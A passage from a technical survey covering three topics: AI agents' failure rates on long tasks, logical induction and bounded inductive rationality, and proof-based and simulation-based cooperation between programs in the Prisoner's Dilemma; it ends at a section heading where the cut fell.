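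In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then a list of words at each turn, and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers. The task requires no planning and little knowledge, so failures come from execution. Larger models executed more turns correctly, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, and increasing model size alone didn't solve the problem. Letting models reason before answering largely solved it. In a test of how many steps a model could execute in one turn, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet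 4 managed 432.

On more realistic tasks, a constant failure rate at first seemed to fit well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) reanalysed results from the research organisation METR, which tested AI agents on 170 software, security, reasoning and machine-learning tasks and measured each task's length by how long humans took to complete it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every human-minute of work, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length, called the half-life. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should then be about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32, given the noise. Under a constant failure rate,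 tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter for 99% reliability than for 50%.

Humans did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. One possible reason is that people recover from mistakes more often. Another is that the data combine people of different ability. Ord noted that differences between tasks could similarly affect the results for AI.

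Later analyses appeared to show AI agents failing less often per minute as a task goes on, and Ord changed his mind in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths don't establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 72% of 10-minute tasks. If the same constant failure rate applied to every task, it would succeed on 4% of 100-minute tasks. It succeeds on 25%, because the easier half of the tasks accounts for nearly all the successes at that length. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

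Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a 10-minute task both succeed as often as one run of a 20-minute task, here 56% of the time, however much the tasks differ. Two successes are at most that common if the rate falls during a task, and at least that common if it rises. In METR's data, no model's results clearly suggested a falling rate. The results for the five frontier models in METR's first release suggested a rising one, but in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

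Zhao's test assumes that separate runs are independent, that difficulty per minute doesn't depend on length, and that a long task is like a short one that continues. The data can't confirm these assumptions. Two runs may also agree because human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids this last problem by extending the same task, and accuracy fell as the task got longer, at least for models that didn't reason first.

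These success rates don't show whether a model fails in the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this by running models repeatedly on the same problem and dividing their error into bias² and variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one whose answers change between runs has variance. "Error-incoherence" is the paper's term for the share of error due to variance. This share rose as models reasoned or acted for longer on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests, even after allowing for differences in difficulty. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger models had higher error-incoherence than smaller ones.

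Simply adding up errors would have the opposite effect, with variance making up a smaller share of the error as the number of steps grows. If each step adds an error with mean b and standard deviation s, then after T steps bias² is T²b² and variance is Ts². With b a tenth of s, variance makes up 99% of the error after one step, 50% after 100 steps and 1% after 10,000. The models may differ from this because the study scores final outcomes, and a random slip early on can send each run towards a different wrong answer. Systematic errors can also grow while variance's share rises. For example, if bias² doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 while variance grows from 0.01 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

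## Beliefs that no bounded bettor can exploit without limit

By de Finetti's theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent probabilities, but coherence is much harder when the events include mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that gives the claim a probability of 10% because it hasn't calculated the digit is incoherent, and a trader who has calculated it can make a guaranteed profit.

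A faster computer wouldn't make an agent fully coherent. A coherent agent gives probability 1 to every statement that its axioms prove and 0 to every statement that they refute. If a program could compute such probabilities for all statements of arithmetic, it could separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by checking which probabilities were above one half. Logicians have shown that no program can do this, however long it runs.

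Logical induction allows imperfect beliefs, provided that no bettor with limited computing time can win an unlimited amount from them while risking only a limited amount.

### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the agent posts new prices and must buy or sell at them. A slow "deductive process" also publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of standard arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

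A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day. Its orders may depend on all the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true by considering every assignment of "true" and "false" that doesn't contradict the published theorems. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

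Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked less than $50 by then and gains 50 cents a day afterward, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" has a proof, but neither A nor B does. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10.

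### How to construct the prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program whenever it exceeds the time that the polynomial allows. The list includes every efficiently computable trader. The kth trader starts on day k.
2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars. If a trader would never have lost that much, its copy makes the same trades.
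3. Combine them. The algorithm adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2, and it exploits the market if any trader on the list does.
4. Find prices that leave the combined trader no profit. Take any list of prices, add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy (or subtract the number it would sell), and keep the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain whichever sentences are true.
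5. Approximate those prices. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain stays below $1 forever, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if orders change continuously with prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys the sentence below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would profit at every price. Logical induction therefore allows only continuous traders, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must place no order at some price in between.

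### What the criterion forces

Suppose a program takes a whole number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Its running time grows extremely fast with n. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the run may take longer than anyone can wait.

Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is below 99 cents for infinitely many n. A trader can buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. It never risks more than 99 cents of its own money, and it gains at least a cent each time, so its profit has no limit. A logical inductor must therefore price the nth sentence at 99 cents or more on day n for all large enough n, even if the proof appears a million years later. The same argument works for any price below $1.

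Logical inductors also learn statistical patterns. If no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents while the digit is still unknown. A program that priced every sentence at zero until it found a proof would also end up right about every theorem, but it would never learn such patterns.

### What is approximate about it

The logical induction criterion contains no ε that measures how incoherent the prices are on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each price converges and that the limits form a coherent probability distribution. Prices must converge because if one kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high. But they also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion holds, so a logical inductor could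 price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for the first billion days.

There also can't be a general deadline. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any ε, and compute a day after which the price must exceed 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while also searching for an ε and a day after its deadline on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its price settles strictly below $1, as in any logical inductor, and the second search succeeds. The two searches together would tell us whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. A narrower family of sentences might still have a computable deadline.

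The construction limits how much each trader can win. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never be ahead by more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. If the list is ordered by program length, a 30-bit program is around the billionth, and its limit is roughly 2 to the power of a billion dollars. Even if the limit were small, we still wouldn't know when the prices become accurate, because the trader may spend most of its time waiting for proofs.

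Calibration is also approximate. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and all the sentences in a group are true or false together, depending on an unpredictable digit of π that differs for each group. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and a false group of 10,000 after it would reverse this. Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee that prices match the frequency of truth in the long run only if that frequency settles down or the agent learns earlier results soon enough.

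The algorithm is also impractically slow. To check one list of prices for m sentences, it may have to consider 2ᵐ assignments of "true" and "false", or about 10³⁰ for 100 sentences, and it tries lists until one works. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory lacks useful estimates of how much computation a task needs. This gap matters for proposed applications such as the one in *Math for AI safety* (2026), which suggests using logical induction, while the search for a proof continues, to estimate whether another program will cooperate. The criterion guarantees nothing about the estimate on the day the agent has to act.

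### Learning methods that have rates

No-regret learning gives guarantees after a stated number of rounds. In each round, an agent follows one of N experts, then sees how much each expert lost, between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. In the exponential weights algorithm, every expert starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the agent multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and it picks experts at random in proportion to their weights. The total weight W gives a bound on the regret:

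1. W starts at N. In a round where the agent's expected loss is ℓ, ln W changes by at most −ηℓ + η²/8, by a standard inequality for bounded random quantities.
2. After T rounds with a total expected loss of L, ln W is therefore at most ln N − ηL + η²T/8.
3. If the best expert's total loss is L*, its weight alone is e^(−ηL*), so ln W is at least −ηL*.
4. Hence L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √(T ln N/2).

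With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most 186, or 0.019 per round. A million experts would raise the total bound only to 263, and a million rounds with 1,000 experts would lower the per-round bound to 0.0019.

The agent has to randomize because, as *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) explains, any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence will fail to learn some computable sequence. In one such sequence, each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program is then always wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, so the program's regret averages at least half a point per round.

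Logical induction gives up convergence rates, which lets it handle sentences whose truth is learned after an unlimited delay or never. If the proof of the nth sentence takes 2ⁿ days, only 13 results arrive in the first 10,000 days. The regret bound for 1,000 experts over 13 rounds is 6.7, or about half a point per round, which is almost useless. Logical induction also covers all sentences at once, including logical relations between them such as "A or B". Exponential weights can also handle an infinite list of competitors, by giving the kth expert a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ, which replaces ln N with k ln 2 in the bound.

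Some recent prediction markets converge quickly, but their problem is easier because prices only have to reach what the traders already believe, whereas a logical inductor has to learn which traders are right. In *Trade-Adaptive Aggregation of Probabilistic Financial Forecasts* (2026), a series of traders who share one belief move the prices towards it, and the remaining error eventually shrinks by a constant factor with each trade. In experiments in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025), prices converged at a speed proportional to the traders' budgets.

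### From beliefs to choices

An agent can't simply maximize expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, because it would have to predict the results of options it doesn't take, and it never finds out whether those predictions were right. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore proposes a criterion that uses only the rewards an agent receives.

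In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations. By the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, its rewards on those tests must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

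Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies, and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always equals the promised amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will earn 1/2 on average, so its estimate must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. To earn what it estimates, the agent must choose the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

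Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole account balance if that is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowances. In the paper's example, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) in round n, so the allowances total about 16 over 10,000 rounds, and the average overestimate is at most about 0.0016 per round.

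The testing condition holds only in the limit, so a better hypothesis can go untested for a very long time. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.4 per round and the tenth would reliably earn 0.5. The tenth can't win an auction until its accumulated allowance reaches 0.4, which takes about 10¹⁷ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the theory's requirements and cuts the wait to about 430 rounds, but it raises the limit on total overestimation over 10,000 rounds to 327, or 0.033 per round.

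The auction also implies a finite-time bound for hypotheses that always keep their promises. Their balances never fall, so once such a hypothesis's balance reaches the amount it promises, the agent's estimate stays at least that high. The agent's total shortfall against the hypothesis is at most what the agent missed while waiting for that point plus the total overestimate. With the larger allowance, this bound is about 660 over 10,000 rounds for the tenth hypothesis, or 0.066 per round. But for the thousandth hypothesis, if it also promises 0.5, the wait alone could last more than 60 billion rounds, so exponential weights are far better when they apply.

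The auction takes much less computation than logical induction because it doesn't require finding a fixed point. If every hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the agent needs that limit multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent needs some extra time because otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

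Oesterheld and colleagues don't require low regret. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always takes the first option has a regret of 1/2 per round, even though it would have received 0 by choosing the second. Their criterion leads the agent to take the 1/2 in almost every round. Low regret is possible here if the agent has randomness that the environment can't predict, but in other problems low regret can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose an agent chooses option A with probability p, A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. Always choosing B gives no regret but a reward of only 1/4, while always choosing A gives a regret of 1/4 and a reward of 3/4.

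This difference also affects games between learning agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. No-regret learners always end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two boundedly rational inductive agents can instead settle arbitrarily close to mutual cooperation, even though each tries to maximize only its current reward. However, the criterion doesn't determine which outcome they reach, because they can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone.

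## Cooperation by proof when proofs have limited length

Two learning agents can settle near mutual cooperation by playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, but two programs can sometimes cooperate in a single game if each reads the other's code before moving. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Against any fixed move, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. But submitting different code may also change the opponent's move, because the opponent reads that code.

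In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different program. In one of his examples, both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

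Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out how fragile this cooperation is. If one player adds a comment to its code, both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Two programs that follow the same rule but are written in different programming languages also defect. Changing one character in a million halves each player's payoff, so payoffs drop abruptly rather than in proportion to how much the programs differ.

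### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues made an agent's cooperation depend on what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code looks. Their agent FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with one that defects.

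When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them either expected both programs to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong consistent system proves a statement of the form "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. For example, if such a system proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

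Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. This follows from their code, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

A program that found the proof and then defected would do no better than FairBot. Its code would differ from FairBot's, and a FairBot reading that code would find no proof of cooperation and would defect. No program can get 3 against FairBot, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

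### Proofs of at most k characters

The original FairBot searches through proofs of every length, so no computer could run it. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. He writes □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". Proofs can be encoded as whole numbers, so □ₖP is a statement about whole numbers, and the system can be used to prove things about it.

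The argument here needs a limit on the length of the proof of P, which Critch's parametric bounded version of Löb's theorem provides and the ordinary version doesn't. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, □_f(k) p(k) implies p(k). Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

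The budget f(k) has to grow fast enough. A proof about a particular k must contain k, and writing k in binary takes about log₂ k characters, or 20 for a million and 333 for 10¹⁰⁰. The proof of the theorem also needs the system to check its own proofs. Let E(n) be the number of characters it needs to prove that a given proof of n characters exists. Then f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k), for any constant c. The proof goes as follows:

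1. Choose a smaller budget g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k).
2. Construct a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". A standard technique for self-reference, the diagonal lemma, makes this possible.
3. Suppose ψ(k) does have such a proof. The system can then prove "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)" in about g(k) characters, plus a multiple of log k. It can also prove that the short proof of ψ(k) exists, in at most E(g(k)) characters.
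4. Putting these together gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it has fewer than f(k) characters, so p(k) is true by assumption.
5. Steps 3 and 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). But that is what ψ(k) means, so the system has proved ψ(k) for all large k. Call the length of this general proof N.
6. Applying the general proof to a particular k takes about 2N + log₂ k characters. For large enough k this is below g(k), so ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

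When FairBotₖ plays against a copy of itself, p(k) is the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's assumption holds. The two copies therefore cooperate for every k above some threshold.

Critch's proof uses comparisons such as "E(g(k)) is less than f(k) for large k" inside the formal system, so they must be provable there, not just true. *Math for AI safety* lists checking that they are provable in a specific system as part of an open problem.

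### How large the budget must be

If k is too small to write down the statement that the opponent cooperates, both FairBots defect. They get 1 each instead of 2, but nobody can exploit them at any k. Above k̂ they behave as they would with unlimited proofs. If we measure the relaxation by ε = 1/k, the theorem is therefore smooth, with zero error once ε is below 1/k̂. But below k̂ the error doesn't shrink gradually as k grows, and the theorem doesn't rule out the outcome switching several times.

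Nobody has published a value for k̂, but Critch's proof suggests how it depends on the proof length that self-checking takes. Step 6 requires g(k) to be more than 2N, and step 4 requires k to be more than E(g(k)), so the argument works only when k is above about E(2N). If N is 10,000 characters, that bound is about 200,000 characters for E(n) = 10n and about 7 × 10⁶⁸ for E(n) = n¹⁶.

Critch expects E to be roughly linear for systems designed to make proofs easy to check. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for a specific system. That bound is still enough for cooperation at some finite budget, because k eventually outgrows any fixed power of log k. FairBots might also cooperate at budgets much smaller than those at which the proof guarantees cooperation. *Math for AI safety*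 suggests experiments in a weak proof system to find the smallest budget at which they cooperate and check whether it grows polynomially with program length.

Even a modest threshold wouldn't make FairBot practical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ texts of 200 characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore determine what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

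### Programs that differ

Two programs can cooperate by proof even if their code and proof budgets differ. Critch calls a program Aₖ "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters shows that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. He proves that for any two G-fair programs A and B, there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate whenever m and n are both above r.

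The extra allowance G(ℓ) is needed because a proof about the opponent has to refer to the opponent's budget. A program of ℓ characters can contain a number as large as about 2^ℓ, so Critch requires G(ℓ) to exceed 6f(2^ℓ), for some f that meets the growth condition above and grows more slowly than k. If E is linear, f(k) = (log₂ k)² is enough, and the allowance for a 1,000-character opponent is about 6 million characters. If E has degree 16, f(k) = (log₂ k)¹⁷ is enough, and the allowance for the same opponent is about 6 × 10⁵¹ characters.

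To prove the theorem, Critch lets p(k) be "A and B cooperate at all budgets above k". A short proof of p(k) would yield, for each pair of budgets above k, a proof of cooperation short enough for both programs to find. Both would then cooperate, making p(k) true, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies. Adding a comment or changing the programming language no longer makes a difference if the budgets are large enough. However, a program that always cooperates is also G-fair, so fairness alone doesn't protect a program from exploitation.

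### When the proof must show that another search fails

Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. Duclaux and colleagues study FairBot under the name DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and its mirror image, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CupodBots with large proof-search budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous. The argument for cooperation between FairBots applies with the actions swapped, because if there is a short proof that the two CupodBots defect, they find it and defect.

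Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that when both programs have the same budget k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k. Their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. This is impossible because the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, which gives DupocBot 3 and CupodBot 0.

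Even specialists can mispredict how such programs behave. One program in Critch, Dennis and Russell's paper defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everyone if it can search for long enough proofs. Any proof that the program defects can be extended to a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", since the first half is false. Finding that proof would make the program defect, so Löb's theorem implies that it does defect.

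Duclaux and colleagues checked all these results in Lean 4, a programming language that verifies each step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of those lines prove one step of the argument above, that the system can check its own proofs using limited resources. The formalization settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself, for all sufficiently large budgets.

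The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails. For example, a program that defects only against an exact copy of CupodBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. But FairBot has the same limit, and it will cooperate only if it can prove in at most k characters that the program's search fails.

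Sometimes no such proof fits within the length limit. Suppose a program looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found one, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it finds none and defects. No proof of at most k characters shows that it does. For the nine undecided pairings, finding the required proof would mean that the system could also prove, in about n characters, that none of its proofs of up to n characters leads to a contradiction. Logicians know that this takes at least n^c characters for some positive c, but according to Duclaux and colleagues, it is still unknown whether about n characters are enough.

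The same question affects PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues designed to take advantage of unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The original PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for the second condition. When proof length is limited, the only substitute is a larger length budget, and two programs can't each have a larger budget than the other. Duclaux and colleagues construct a PrudentBot with a limited budget and show that it cooperates with FairBot and with itself if the required proofs of failure fit within k characters. If they don't fit, both pairings end in mutual defection. So a limit on proof length may stop PrudentBot from cooperating even when FairBot still cooperates with itself.

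### When programs have only beliefs about each other

Duclaux and colleagues also relax the assumption that programs see each other's exact code. Each program instead receives a probability distribution over a fixed list of possible opponents, with more probability on those that resemble the actual one. For each possible opponent, the modified FairBot tries to prove that the opponent would cooperate if it had the exact code of the program it faced. FairBot then adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α. This version is no longer safe from exploitation, because the actual opponent may not be one of those it counted. Even an opponent it counted may defect, because that opponent also has only a probability distribution over the programs it might face.

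Cooperation requires that the signal reveal something about what the opponent will do. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria then lead to the same outcomes as those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

They measured how much information about the opponent's identity is enough for full cooperation in a list of eight programs. They define transparency as the share of uncertainty about that identity that a signal removes. The signals group programs either by similar behavior or by similar code. The results below show the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

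| α | Behaviour-based signal | Code-based signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 1, any uncertainty prevents cooperation, because the program then gives some probability to an opponent that always defects. At lower values of α, cooperation survives a good deal of uncertainty and then disappears abruptly. For example, with behaviour-based signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium exists at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, and every population reached full cooperation at that transparency.

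Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout. The thresholds also assume that the undecided proofs of failure don't fit within the budget. If they do, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but each α no longer has a single threshold.

### Simulating the opponent

A FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will cooperate defects against an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.999, even when it has complete access to the code. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all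 the others copy it.

With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q on average. If ε is below one half, this payoff is highest at q = 1, so two of these programs are in equilibrium. A program that always defects can exploit this one only with probability ε, which lowers this one's average payoff by ε. For ε = 0.05, the average loss is 0.05 per game, and a chain of simulations averages 20 runs.

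Unlike a search for proofs, this method also degrades gradually if the copying is noisy. Suppose a program that simulates its opponent copies the wrong action with probability η. Two such programs then each defect with probability

(1 − ε)η / (ε + 2η(1 − ε)),

which is roughly η/ε when η is much smaller than ε. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.001, each cooperates about 98% of the time. At η = 0.01 that falls to 86%. Reducing ε to 0.01 makes the program harder to exploit, but if η is still 0.01 it cooperates only 67% of the time, because longer chains give errors more chances to occur. For any fixed ε the result is smooth, but the bound gets worse as ε shrinks. *Math for AI safety* notes that Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since worked out which equilibria simulation can achieve, and that its proponents consider it more robust than the Löbian approach.

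### Cooperating with similar programs

Programs may not need to see or run each other's code to cooperate. As Duclaux and colleagues explain, Oesterheld and co-authors proposed games in 2023 in which each program sees only a number measuring how similar the two programs are, and chooses its probability of cooperating based on that number. This approach is less brittle than Tennenholtz's test for identical code, because adding a comment to one program can lower the similarity slightly without ruling out cooperation.

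For example, suppose two programs each cooperate whenever the other looks similar enough. They pass each other's test with probability s, and a program that always defects passes with probability r. Their average payoff is 1 + s each, while a defector facing one of them averages 1 + 2r. A player therefore gains nothing by switching to constant defection as long as r is at most s/2. If s falls from 1 to 0.99 because the measurement is noisy, each player's average payoff drops by only 0.01. But a similarity measure that mostly reflects formatting could make r almost as large as s, since a defector can copy the formatting too.

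### Replacing proof with high probability

Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces proof, so the usual argument for cooperation does not carry over to a FairBot that cooperates when it is merely very confident that its opponent will. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Abram Demski adds that even small differences between proof systems can determine whether Löbian cooperation succeeds, although such differences should hardly matter to an agent that is almost sure both systems are sound.

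In 2023 Critch described another route to cooperation, based on a result called Payor's lemma, and in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* Demski adapts it to probabilities. Let □x now mean that x has a probability above some fixed level c, such as 0.9. The lemma says that if the system proves "if □(□x → x), then x", then it proves x. Demski's proof is short:

1. x implies "□x → x", because an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is.
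2. So □x implies □(□x → x), because a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it.
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. Together with step 2, this proves □x → x.
4. Anything the system proves has probability 1, so □(□x → x) is also true.
5. By the assumption again, x.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem combines two beliefs to reach a conclusion that can be less probable than either. If x and "x implies y" are each at least 90% probable, y is only guaranteed to be at least 80% probable, which may be below the level c. Demski's step 2 avoids this problem because it starts from a single belief and infers a more probable one.

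To use the lemma in a game, let x be "everyone cooperates". Each player cooperates when it is more than 90% confident that everyone would cooperate if everyone were more than 90% confident of cooperation. If the system can prove that all the players follow this rule, it can also prove that they all cooperate.

Demski presents this result as tentative. The system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and he hadn't shown that his rules are consistent with the other usual laws of probability. A November 2023 follow-up on LessWrong, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, claims that the lemma holds in a logic of this kind. The strategy also assumes that the players already agree on what counts as cooperating. In 2025 Demski was still looking for a general decision procedure that would let agents find a suitable x for themselves.

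## Trusting one's own reasoning with probability instead of proof

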